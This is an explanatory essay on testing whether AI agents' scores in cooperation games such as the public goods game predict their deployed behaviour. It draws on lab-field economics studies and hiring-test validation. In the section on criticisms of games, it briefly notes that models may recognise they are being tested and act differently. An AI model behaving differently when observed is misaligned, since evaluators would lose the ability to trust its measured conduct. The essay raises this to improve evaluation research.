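# Designing predictive validation studies for AI cooperation measures

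## What does it mean for a cooperation score to predict deployed behavior?

A game-based cooperation measure is a score that researchers compute from an AI agent's choices in games where individual and joint interests partly conflict. The games come from game theory and experimental economics, and the best known are the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The agents are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and can act once a developer connects them to tools. Predictive validation tests whether a score forecasts something that happens later, outside the test. Psychologists developed the practice for aptitude and personality tests. For cooperation measures, it means testing whether an agent that shares in a game will also, for example, keep its agreements with other agents once a company or person (its principal) deploys it.

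*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of an AI safety benchmark, notes that test scores already shape procurement guidelines and checks before release, although researchers rarely audit what the scores measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and the reviewers counted as evidence even authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better.

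### A public goods game in numbers

Four players each receive 20 money units and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and pays each player a quarter of it, whatever that player put in. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, an experiment with 182 male volunteers from a German university, used these values. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

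The general rule is:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier ÷ group size) × total contributions

The fraction in brackets, here 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4, is what a player gets back from each unit contributed. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives the two conditions that create the dilemma. If the fraction is below 1, a player who cares only about money does best by contributing nothing. If the fraction times the group size is above 1 (here it is 1.6), the group earns most when everybody contributes everything.

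Language models play the same game through text prompts. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), the agent reads that it belongs to a group and that the pool grows fivefold before being split equally. It must then reply with a whole number from 0 to 20 and a reason of at most 12 words.

Researchers calculate cooperation scores from agents' answers in different ways. Suppose an agent can contribute up to 20 units in each of five rounds and gives 20, 20, 12, 8 and 0. Its mean contribution share is 60%. *The Memory Curse* (2026) instead defines the cooperation rate as how often players choose the strictly cooperative action. Under that definition, only the two rounds of full contribution count, so the same agent scores 40%. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) lets each player divide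 10 units between a private account, a pool for the player's own group of four and a pool for all ten players. Its main score is the average contribution to the group pool, so an agent that gives everything to the ten-player pool would score zero. A claim about "the cooperation score" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the game and the formula.

### Dispositions, capabilities and agent systems

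An agent that contributes nothing may be inclined to keep its money, or it may have misread the payoff rule. Many authors call such an inclination a propensity, meaning a tendency to act one way when able to act otherwise. Misreading the rule is a matter of capability, which reasoning benchmarks and similar tests measure. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, makes the same distinction in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*. It also warns that altruism can be a problem, because an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is easy to exploit and few principals would want to deploy it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperativeness as a tendency to prefer joint outcomes. It treats competitiveness as a separate trait, so an agent can be high on both, as in a team game.

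The difference has a mathematical side, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, worked out. Standard test theory models the probability of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the S-shaped logistic function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

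P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Success is now likely only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and A scales the peak to 1. Negotiation plausibly has this shape, because an agent that never concedes closes no deals and one that always concedes gives away its principal's money. If agents with middling scores get the best results, a study that tests only for a linear relation between cooperation score and outcome could find none even when the two are strongly related.

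Equally capable agents can also differ in disposition. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks that carried a safety risk and on twin tasks that checked only whether the agent could do the work. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2% of the twin tasks, but the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39.3 percentage points. These results measure safety in coding rather than cooperation.

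Companies deploy agent systems, which combine a model with a prompt, tools, memory and settings. Engineers call everything around the model the harness. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, lists tool formats, permission limits, retry rules, memory and logging among its parts. Changing the harness can change behavior even when the model stays the same. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested several models on 156 cases about banking conduct rules under five harnesses. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model (93.6% of cases correct) when a reviewer checked the work and the least compliant (82.1%) when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching. The exact ranking of the models is uncertain, because models close in rank had overlapping confidence intervals and the test for whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of significance (p =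 0.07). There is stronger evidence for the drop within that one model, which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) also found that safety behavior can change under a harness, and recommends repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or orchestration change. Similarly, a cooperation score from a bare model given a game prompt may not predict how the same model behaves inside a purchasing agent, so the prediction needs to be tested.

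### Four kinds of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes studies in which an investigator gives a test, obtains an independent measure of some outcome (the criterion) on the same subjects, and computes a correlation. When the investigator measures the criterion some time after the test, the correlation is evidence of *predictive validity*. For example, an investigator could correlate agent systems' contribution shares in March with the rate at which the same systems break agreements from April to June.

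*Concurrent validity* is how well a test's scores agree with a criterion measured at about the same time. Researchers often check it when they want to replace a test with one that is easier to run. If agents' scores in a five-round game closely match their scores in a fifty-round game run the same day, the short game can replace the long one, but the match doesn't show whether either game predicts how the agents will behave in deployment.

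*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the attribute the test's makers meant to measure. The public goods prompt quoted above, for example, also tells the agent that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high. The statement is true, but an agent that contributes 20 tokens after reading it may be responding to a hint, and the score would then partly measure how agents respond to suggestions. A researcher could remove the sentence and see how far contributions fall. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should set out how they expect a construct to relate to other measures before they build the test. For cooperativeness, these relations might include a strong link to keeping promises and a weak one to arithmetic.

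*Incremental validity* is the improvement in prediction from adding a score to predictors already available. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea to the psychologist Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that an applied test must improve on information that assessors routinely have. Suppose an instruction-following benchmark explains 30% of the variation in how often agents break agreements, and adding the game score raises the figure to 31%. The game score may correlate well with the outcome on its own and still add too little to be worth collecting.

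Prediction does not require understanding the construct. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, a public goods score that mostly reflects obedience to hints could still predict whether agents keep agreements, if obedient agents also keep them. But to use the score in a setting where nobody has measured the correlation, Cronbach and Meehl say, the user has to rely on accumulated knowledge of the construct.

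### The claim in full

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, a critique of how developers evaluate AI agents, puts the predictive question as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. That is the right question, but it needs more parts before anyone can answer it. The full form of the claim is that *the score of a given agent system, taken at one date, forecasts a named outcome in a named population of interactions over a named period*. A filled-in version might read:

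> A purchasing agent has a fixed model version, prompt, tools, memory and settings. On 1 March, it plays 200 four-player public goods games. Its mean contribution share in those games forecasts the share of accepted orders that it cancels without notice from 1 April to 30 June, in all its dealings with other firms' agents on one marketplace.

A study would test this across many agent systems and specify the direction and size of the relationship, for instance that systems scoring ten points higher cancel a fifth fewer orders. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a correlation adequately describes predictive validity when it is reported with the experimental and sampling conditions.

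The looser claim that "agents that cooperate in games behave well toward other agents" is hard to refute because it doesn't specify the outcome, population, agent system or period in advance. If a high-scoring agent cancels many orders, a defender of the measure can reply that cancelling orders is a commercial decision unrelated to cooperation, that this marketplace was unusually harsh, that the company may have edited the prompt in April, or that three months may have been too short for the disposition to show. Any of these replies could be true. The claim is also too easy to support, because a researcher with a dozen recorded outcomes can usually find one that lines up with the scores and call it the behavior in question.

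### Ranking, forecasting and setting a threshold

Even a fully stated claim can be good enough for one use and useless for another. Suppose a score-based model forecasts that three agent systems will break 10%, 20% and 40% of their agreements, but in deployment they break 1%, 2% and 4%. A buyer who only wants the most reliable of the three can still use the forecasts, because they rank the systems correctly. An insurer who used them to set premiums would have charged ten times too much. Ranking systems requires evidence that higher scorers do better on the named outcome, and forecasting rates also requires calibration, meaning that the forecast rates match the rates later observed.

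A ranking also holds only for the outcome researchers checked. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* points out that two models with the same total score on a safety benchmark can differ sharply on a specific behavior. A cooperation score averaged over several games has the same weakness.

A score threshold for release or purchase can err by passing exploitative systems or by blocking harmless ones. If 10 of 200 agent systems would seriously exploit their counterparties, a cut-off that stops 8 of those 10 and wrongly stops one in ten of the harmless systems blocks 27 systems, 19 of them harmless. Whether that is a good rule depends on how much damage the 8 would have done, how much the delays cost, and how common exploitative systems are. Hunsley and Meyer recount earlier warnings that a test's added value at one base rate may not carry over to another, and that for very rare events the gain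 is likely to be extremely small. So a developer who wants a release threshold needs error rates at that cut-off, measured in a population like the one the rule will govern, because a correlation across all systems doesn't provide them.

Caban proposes that when scores gate deployment, raters should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, compared with 0.67 for exploratory work. This standard concerns reliability, the share of variation in a score that reflects stable differences rather than noise, and Caban stresses that raters can agree perfectly about a distorted input. A public goods score hardly needs raters, since a program can count tokens. The standard would matter more for the criterion, where somebody has to judge whether an agent broke its word.

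### The case against games, and a reply

Cecilia Elena Tilli (2025), in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that toy experiments with current language models cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. One of her reasons is that classic games are easy to score but too simple to generalize from, while in richer scenarios an observer can no longer tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. She adds that current agents react strongly to framing unrelated to the game's structure, and that their training data probably contain the famous games.

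Her point about strategic incompetence is less familiar. An agent that is bad at pursuing goals may "cooperate" without any strategic intention, and an observer who mistakes this for a safe disposition is falsely reassured. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and act differently, and a prisoner's dilemma bears very little resemblance to the work agents now do.

Tilli proposes breaking cooperative behavior into component properties and studying each one. Some of this work would establish how a property affects the outcomes of interactions between agents, and the rest would measure how far a given agent has it. As an example of such an effect, she cites a finding that agents produce more sustainable outcomes when they consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do. Her list has five clusters: basic motivations, modelling of oneself and others, communication and commitment,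 behavior around norms, and strategic intelligence. It includes propensities, such as keeping commitments even when this puts the agent at a disadvantage, and capabilities, such as working out what other agents want. Researchers can probe a single property with many different tasks, which helps to separate it from reasoning skill and the effects of wording, and some of those tasks may be harder to recognize as tests. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents. The foundation has since made the link from individual properties to system-level outcomes a funding topic in *The Science of Agent Networks*.

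Tilli's doubts are empirical, and each implies something that a validation study could observe. If games are too simple, their scores should show little or no relation to deployed outcomes. The block test shows that simplicity alone does not settle this, but data justify using that test, and a game would need the same support. If framing dominates, one agent system's score should vary widely between wordings of the same game. If agents recognize the test, they should be more generous in the game than in ordinary work.

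Researchers can also test whether an agent cooperates out of incompetence by trying to separate what it wants from how well it decides. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) attempts this in a public goods game and two other social dilemmas, with a scripted partner. Even if a cooperation score reflects incompetence, it may predict deployed behavior for a while. An agent that shares because it cannot see the advantage of keeping may go on sharing in deployment for the same reason, but the forecast may fail once its developer releases a more capable model.

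Component properties need the same validation as games. A trustworthiness score is only a test result until someone shows that it predicts whether agents keep their commitments, and the first strand of Tilli's own program is a search for such links. She also accepts that simulated scenarios can be used to check whether agents with given properties produce the predicted outcomes, though she rejects them as the basis of evaluation. A validation study tests the same sort of hypothesis using deployment records instead of simulations.

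Tilli expects that the propensities of current models mostly reflect fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behavior, and that they reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes. No study of current agents can refute the expectation about future ones. A claim in the full form does not cover those future agents, so a developer who wants to rely on the score for a new generation of systems has to collect new outcomes and test the score again.

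## Do cooperation games predict how people behave outside the laboratory?

Since about 2000, economists have compared people's choices in cooperation games with what the same people do in ordinary life. On average, the two are weakly related. The relation is much stronger when researchers average over many game choices and many everyday acts, or design a game to resemble the behavior they want to predict.

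### Levitt and List against Camerer

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that money explains only part of what people do in these games. They named five other influences: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who volunteers for experiments, and the size of the stakes. In their model, the satisfaction that person i gets from an action a has two parts:

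Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v)

In Levitt and List's model, people consider both how an action affects their wealth and its moral payoff, which depends on the stakes, the strength of the social norm against the action, and the degree of scrutiny. More scrutiny lowers the moral payoff of a selfish choice, so people give up more money to avoid making one. Higher stakes usually make people more selfish. Laboratory players know that an experimenter records every choice, and they mostly play for small sums, so Levitt and List expected games to exaggerate generosity.

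In an experiment that List published in 2006, buyers made price offers and sellers then chose what quality to deliver. Sellers from a working market rewarded generous offers in the laboratory. In their own market, they acted much closer to pure self-interest, and much of the apparent generosity that remained came from concern for their reputations.

This argument is mainly about average generosity, and a game can misestimate the average but still rank people correctly. If an observer's presence adds £2 to everybody's gift, the order of givers stays the same. But if it raises only the gifts of people who would otherwise keep everything, the stingy and the generous become hard to tell apart. Both cases are possible in the model, because each person has their own moral payoff.

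Colin Camerer, another experimental economist, replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011; discussed in Kremer's *Generalizing from Lab Experiments*, 2024). He held that experiments aim to find general relations between incentives and behavior, so matching one particular setting is not a special test of them. He saw no evidence that the usual features of laboratories distort the results, and thought that studies designed to compare the laboratory and the field closely had mostly found that the two agree. Al-Ubaydli and List answered in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong conclusions require more field experiments that connect the laboratory and the field.

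Camerer's first point is a fair defense of experiments that test theories. It doesn't justify using a game score to choose between people or between AI agents, because that use depends entirely on how well the game matches a particular setting.

### Seven games and five requests for help

Many studies had compared one game with one outcome, so their findings could easily be due to chance. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared several games with several outcomes in the same people. They recruited 363 volunteers, mostly current and former students of the University of London, who came to a laboratory on three days in one week.

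On the first day, the volunteers filled in a 20-item questionnaire about past good deeds, such as giving money to a stranger. On the second day, they played seven games once each, for real money:

- In two *dictator games*, one player divided £10 with another player, who had no say.
- In two *ultimatum games*, the second player could reject the proposed split, which left both with nothing.
- In two *trust games*, the first player could send money to the second. The experimenters tripled it, and the second player chose how much to send back.
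- In one public goods game, four players each had £10, and the experimenters doubled the pot.

On the third day, the volunteers did an unrelated task, collected £30 in small notes and coins, and left. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five things.

| Request | People | Share who agreed or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Help carrying two light boxes | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a short call | 44 | 70% |
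| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The researchers correlated eight game decisions with these five outcomes and with a sixth that pooled the three kinds of donation. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three. That correlation, 0.54, was between sending money in the trust game and giving to the children's charity, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez thought it was probably a fluke. Three of the eight decisions correlated significantly with the total questionnaire score, but none of them above 0.2. *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, LSE's summary of the published version, reports that one correlation in 40 was significant,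 and none after correction for the number of tests.

The test could easily have missed a real correlation. Each volunteer faced only one request, and only six people refused to carry the boxes, which left little variation to predict. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to count as significant. About 400 people would have to face the same request to give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.14. Small samples probably don't explain the whole result, though. If all 40 true correlations had been 0.14, five or six should have been significant even in groups of this size. This shortfall is not conclusive, because each person made several of the game decisions and the 40 tests therefore overlap.

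*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) includes a meta-analysis of earlier studies that compared games with field behavior. The average correlation was 0.14, and 39.7% of the correlations were significant. With a correlation of 0.14, behavior in the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in field behavior. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the more generous half of players has about a 54% chance of being in the more generous half outside the laboratory. The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to write up and publish positive results.

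### The studies that found a relation

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) classed seven earlier studies as finding a correlation, five as finding none and 14 as mixed. Some of the studies that found a correlation are good evidence, and these have features in common.

Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011), in *A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, found that fishermen who contributed more in a public goods game exploited their shared fishing grounds less in their daily work. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues (2010) compared 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia and found that groups with more conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do, managed their forests better. In both studies, the outcome resulted from months or years of choices, and people faced much the same dilemma at work as in the game.

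In *Free Riding in the Lab and in the Field*, Florian Englmaier and Georg Gebhardt (2010) had people play a public goods game and also do a real job, registering books in a library. Contributions in the game correlated with effort on the job when the job had the structure of a public good, but not in two control versions without that structure. The controls make this better evidence than the correlation alone, since a general tendency to please researchers should have produced a correlation in all three versions.

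Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier (2008) compared how much students gave in a donation experiment with how much they gave to university charities. The students were more generous in the experiment, as Levitt and List would expect, but those who gave more in one setting also tended to give more in the other. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez count this study as mixed. Donation experiments may therefore help rank people by generosity, but they may overestimate how much people give elsewhere.

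Behavior in a game can also correlate with behavior at work because people's work shapes how they play. *Where do social preferences come from?* (2015) studied teams of fishermen who regularly divide an unpredictable catch. Their sharing norms at work correlated with how they shared in the laboratory, and the correlation was stronger among men who had lived with a norm for longer. Most of these habits existed before anyone played the game, so the correlations are closer to evidence of concurrent validity than of predictive validity. We can't tell from them whether a fisherman's score would still predict his behavior after he joined a crew with different rules.

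### Consistent across games

People who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) found this pattern in decisions from more than 1,400 people, and the correlations were just as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. The researchers called this stable tendency a "cooperative phenotype". Cooperation in the games also correlated with self-reported cooperation and with helping in a task that required effort, but not with willingness to punish others for breaking norms.

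Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found the same consistency. Two thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, and some exceeded 0.4. Yet the same decisions barely predicted who would lend a phone. Agreement between games is evidence that they measure something in common, which could be generosity or a habit of playing economic games in a particular way.

### One act or many

A very helpful person may still refuse to carry a box because of a sore back or a train to catch. Such circumstances make a single act a noisy measure of helpfulness, and noise in either the game or the real-world measure weakens the correlation between them. Averaging over many acts reduces this noise.

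Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked people's everyday good deeds for 14 days and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. Choices in the games correlated poorly with single deeds, but predicted behavior much better as the researchers added up more deeds and more rounds of play. Statistical methods that allow for measurement error improved the prediction further. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, similarly combined many trials of three games and compared the results with a wide range of reported behavior, from donations to commuting.

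Both studies relied on people's accounts of their own conduct, and someone who likes to appear generous may give more in a game and remember more good deeds. Averaging only the outcome may not be enough either. The London study's 20-item questionnaire already summed many acts, but its correlation with choices from games played once was still below 0.2.

### How closely the game resembles the outcome

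Researchers can also make the game more like the situation they care about. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, did so in three experiments with 440 people. They started from the standard dictator game and added features of a real charity collection one at a time. A few days after the game, each participant crossed a university square where an assistant with a bucket asked for a donation. Some weeks later, participants received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded how far they clicked through.

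| Game | Correlation with donation in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Split €5 with another participant | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Split €5 with a charity | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Earn the €5 first, then split it with a charity | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Earn the money, then meet a collector in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Prediction improved most when participants had to earn the money. Before that change, participants who later gave nothing in the square had donated an average of €1.96 in the charity game. Adding the collector made only a small further difference, which could be due to chance. The last version of the game explained 43% of the variation in donations, ten times as much as the standard game. Personality and empathy questionnaires predicted donations about as poorly as the standard game.

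The last game closely resembled the outcome it was used to predict. In the game, a woman with a bucket asked for money for a medical charity, and a few days later a different woman with a bucket asked for money for a similar charity in the square. People may have repeated their earlier answer. Wang and Navarro-Martinez ran control groups who skipped the game, and these groups gave about as much in the square as everyone else, so the game didn't noticeably change the average donation. But individuals may still have tried to be consistent with their earlier choice, which would raise the correlation without changing the average.

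None of the four games predicted the other outcome, interest in volunteering, and the two more realistic games had correlations with it close to zero. Donating in the square and interest in volunteering were also unrelated to each other, with a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people, so a researcher has to choose what to predict. Wang and Navarro-Martinez recommend realistic games for predicting a specific behavior, and think abstract games, averaged over many rounds, can be useful for measuring a general tendency.

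### What experimenters expect the games to predict

*Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) examined what economists expect the games to predict, using a literature review and a survey of the mailing list of the Economic Science Association, the main society of experimental economists. Of 52 papers in the five leading economics journals that used these games without field data, 34 mentioned real settings to which the results should apply. A language model found such claims in 382 of 433 papers from six other journals.

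The survey's 89 respondents rated 22 kinds of setting for how closely they expected behavior there to follow behavior in the games. They also rated two extra settings included as a check, saving for retirement and avoiding financial information, which came last as expected. Respondents also described settings for each game in their own words. Nearly half of the answers for the dictator game concerned charity. For the ultimatum game the most common category was negotiation (23%), and for the trust game finance and investment tied with social and household life (19% each). Answers for the public goods game were more scattered, with social and household life, environmental policy, taxation, and behavior in groups and teams each receiving between 11% and 14%.

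In a ranking of 22 settings based on the survey and the literature, social and household life came first and charity second. Negotiation came eighth, firms' behavior and pricing twelfth, and business meetings thirteenth. So economists expect these games to apply less to the commercial work that companies might give to AI agents than to social life or charity, although the ultimatum game could plausibly apply to negotiation. These are only expectations, and the London study did not support the one about charity. Economists linked the dictator game to charity more than to anything else, but in that study it predicted none of the three kinds of donation.

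Such a list can still help researchers choose an outcome before a study begins. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez complained that researchers had linked the games to behaviors as different as catching shrimp, drinking beer and voting for parent representatives at schools.

### From people to AI agents

Several of these lessons apply to AI agents. An agent's cancellation rate over 5,000 orders is a better outcome to predict than whether it cancelled one order. A game in which the agent trades with its usual tools and prompt should predict its trading better than a bare public goods game, though it may not predict how the agent shares computing time with other agents. A study that tests eight scores against six outcomes should report all 48 results.

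Retesting is much easier with agents than with people. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had people play each game only once because repetition lets players learn from feedback and build reputations. A researcher can wipe an agent's memory and run the same game thousands of times, which removes most of the random error from its score. Wiping the memory also prevents the agent from trying to be consistent with how it played when its behavior is later measured outside the game. But in a study of whether higher-scoring systems behave better, each agent system counts as only one case, however many times it is run, whereas the London study had 363 people.

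The influences that Levitt and List identified take a different form with AI agents. Researchers choose which agents to test instead of relying on volunteers, and they may not choose the ones that companies deploy. Money is a harder problem. People who had earned their €5 behaved in the laboratory much as they did in the square, but an agent told that it has 20 tokens owns nothing in either place. Once deployed, it spends its principal's money. A person who is generous with their own wages may be strict with an employer's budget, and the dictator game was not designed to measure how people spend someone else's money.

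Agents may also have seen the games in training, as Tilli warned. Levitt and List report that people typically contribute about half of what they have in a one-shot public goods game. An agent that contributes 10 of its 20 tokens may be weighing its own interest against the group's, or it may be reproducing this well-known finding. Repeating the game won't show which, because an agent can repeat a memorized answer every time, making the score look very reliable. Researchers would have to present the same payoff structure in an unfamiliar story with unfamiliar numbers and see whether the agent still contributes half.

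## What do personnel selection and violence risk assessment require of a predictive test?

Employers test job applicants to forecast how well they will work. Prisons, courts and psychiatric hospitals score people to forecast who will be violent. For decades, researchers in both fields have compared such forecasts with later events, and most of what they learned applies to AI cooperation scores. The lessons that assume there are many test-takers, and that they stay the same after the test, are the hardest to transfer because AI models are few and their developers can change them.

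### The professional rules

The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use (quoted in Petersen's *Validity*, a chapter of an open textbook). Three US organizations jointly publish the *Standards*: AERA (educational research), APA (psychology) and NCME (educational measurement).

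Under this definition, a test is valid for a particular use, not in general. The 2014 edition recommends stating the claims behind each use. If a mathematics test is used to place students in an advanced course, the claims include that the course requires certain skills, that the test covers them, and that scores don't depend much on irrelevant abilities such as writing. Someone who wants to choose purchasing agents by their public goods scores would have to argue that purchasing involves similar conflicts of interest, that the prompt's wording has little effect on the score, and that higher-scoring agents later treat their counterparties better. A predictive study directly tests only the last of these claims.

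The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology applies the same approach to hiring in its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which the American Psychological Association approved as an official statement. According to the *Principles*, whether a study relating test scores to an outcome is feasible depends mainly on having a suitable outcome measure, a representative sample and enough statistical power to detect a relation.

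The most specific rules are in the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law against discrimination at work, and three other federal agencies adopted the guidelines with it. For studies that relate scores to an outcome, the main requirements are:

- The data must show that the test is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of job performance."
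- Test scores must "not enter into any judgments of employee adequacy" that serve as the outcome. A supervisor who knows that a worker scored well may rate the work more kindly.
- The people in the study should, as far as feasible, resemble the candidates normally available for the job.
- The relation should normally be statistically significant at the 5% level, but "there are no minimum correlation coefficients applicable to all employment situations."
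- Researchers who try many tests and report the few that worked, or who fit the best weights to one sample, need a safeguard such as a large sample or a check on new data.
- A report that adjusts a correlation must also give the unadjusted figure.

The guidelines also reject several substitutes for evidence of validity, including testimonials, a test's reputation and "assumptions of validity based on a procedure's name or descriptive labels." By this standard, the word "cooperation" in a benchmark's title is not evidence that the benchmark is valid. The evidence must also support the way an employer uses the score. For example, data that justify a pass mark may not justify ranking everybody who passed.

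These guidelines are losing their legal force in the United States. They require validation only when a test leads an employer to select people of some race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC's proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The dispute is about liability for discrimination, so it is no reason to doubt the statistical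 advice. The guidelines never covered AI agents, but a researcher can still use them as a checklist.

### Range restriction

An employer learns how well people work only after hiring them. If it hires high scorers, their scores vary less than those of all applicants, so the correlation between score and performance shrinks. Psychologists call this range restriction.

Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 (a measure of how widely they spread), and the employer hires the top half. The standard deviation among the people it hires is only about 6. A correlation of 0.40 among all applicants would then appear as about 0.25 among employees. The standard correction works backwards from the smaller figure:

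R = r·u ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1)), where u = S ÷ s

Here r is the correlation among employees, s is the standard deviation of their scores, S is the standard deviation among all applicants, and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. In the example, u is 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67. The top of the fraction is 0.25 × 1.67 = 0.417, the bottom is √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.78) = 1.054, and R is 0.40.

The formula assumes that the employer selected people on the test score itself, that score and performance follow a straight line over the whole range, and that performance varies equally around that line at every score. The data cannot confirm the last two assumptions for rejected applicants. A straight line is doubtful for cooperation scores because negotiating agents may do worst at both extremes, as in the curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues proposed for propensities. The formula would then extend the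 line into a range where the relation bends.

A sample can also be too varied. Suppose deployed agent systems' scores have a standard deviation of 6 and correlate 0.25 with keeping agreements. Adding old, weak models and agents instructed to be selfish might triple the standard deviation to 18. By the same formula, the correlation would rise to 0.61, although the score would be no better at telling deployed systems apart. The EEOC also guards against this problem by requiring a range of scores that gives results representative of the range normally expected.

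### How over-correction misled employers

In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of 85 years of research on hiring methods. They estimated a correlation of 0.51 between tests of general mental ability and job performance, after correcting for range restriction and unreliable performance ratings.

Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that many such estimates were too high. In most of the underlying studies, the people tested already had the job. Their employers had usually not used the test to hire them, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. But the researchers who pooled these studies often corrected all of them by a factor taken from a smaller group of studies in which employers had used the test to hire.

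| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of these changes also reflect newer data. The share of variation in performance that mental ability test scores account for fell from 26% to about 10%. The ranking changed too, with structured interviews now clearly ahead of mental ability tests and work samples. An employer who chose a method using the older figures might therefore have chosen differently with the newer ones.

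The same error could affect the numerical example above. If the employees' standard deviation was really 9, the right correction would raise the correlation from 0.25 to only 0.28. A researcher who borrowed the factor of 1.67 from another study would report 0.40, doubling the share of variation that the test seems to explain.

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth disputed the lower estimates in a 2023 reply. They argued that the range of scores can also be narrowed among existing employees, since employers hire and dismiss people on qualities related to the test. Omitting the correction would then make a test look less predictive than it is. Sackett and colleagues accept correction when there is a credible estimate of how much selection narrowed the range in the studies at hand.

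For AI agents, such an estimate will often be missing. Employers usually have the scores of people they turned down, but outsiders rarely see the scores of a developer's unreleased models, and they can't calculate S without them. A researcher without S should report the uncorrected correlation as the main result, and could add corrected values for several stated guesses about S.

### Discrimination and calibration in violence prediction

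Violence risk instruments combine information such as a person's age, past offenses and drug use into a score or a risk category. Researchers check whether people who later become violent tend to have higher scores (discrimination) and whether the forecast rates of violence match the actual rates (calibration).

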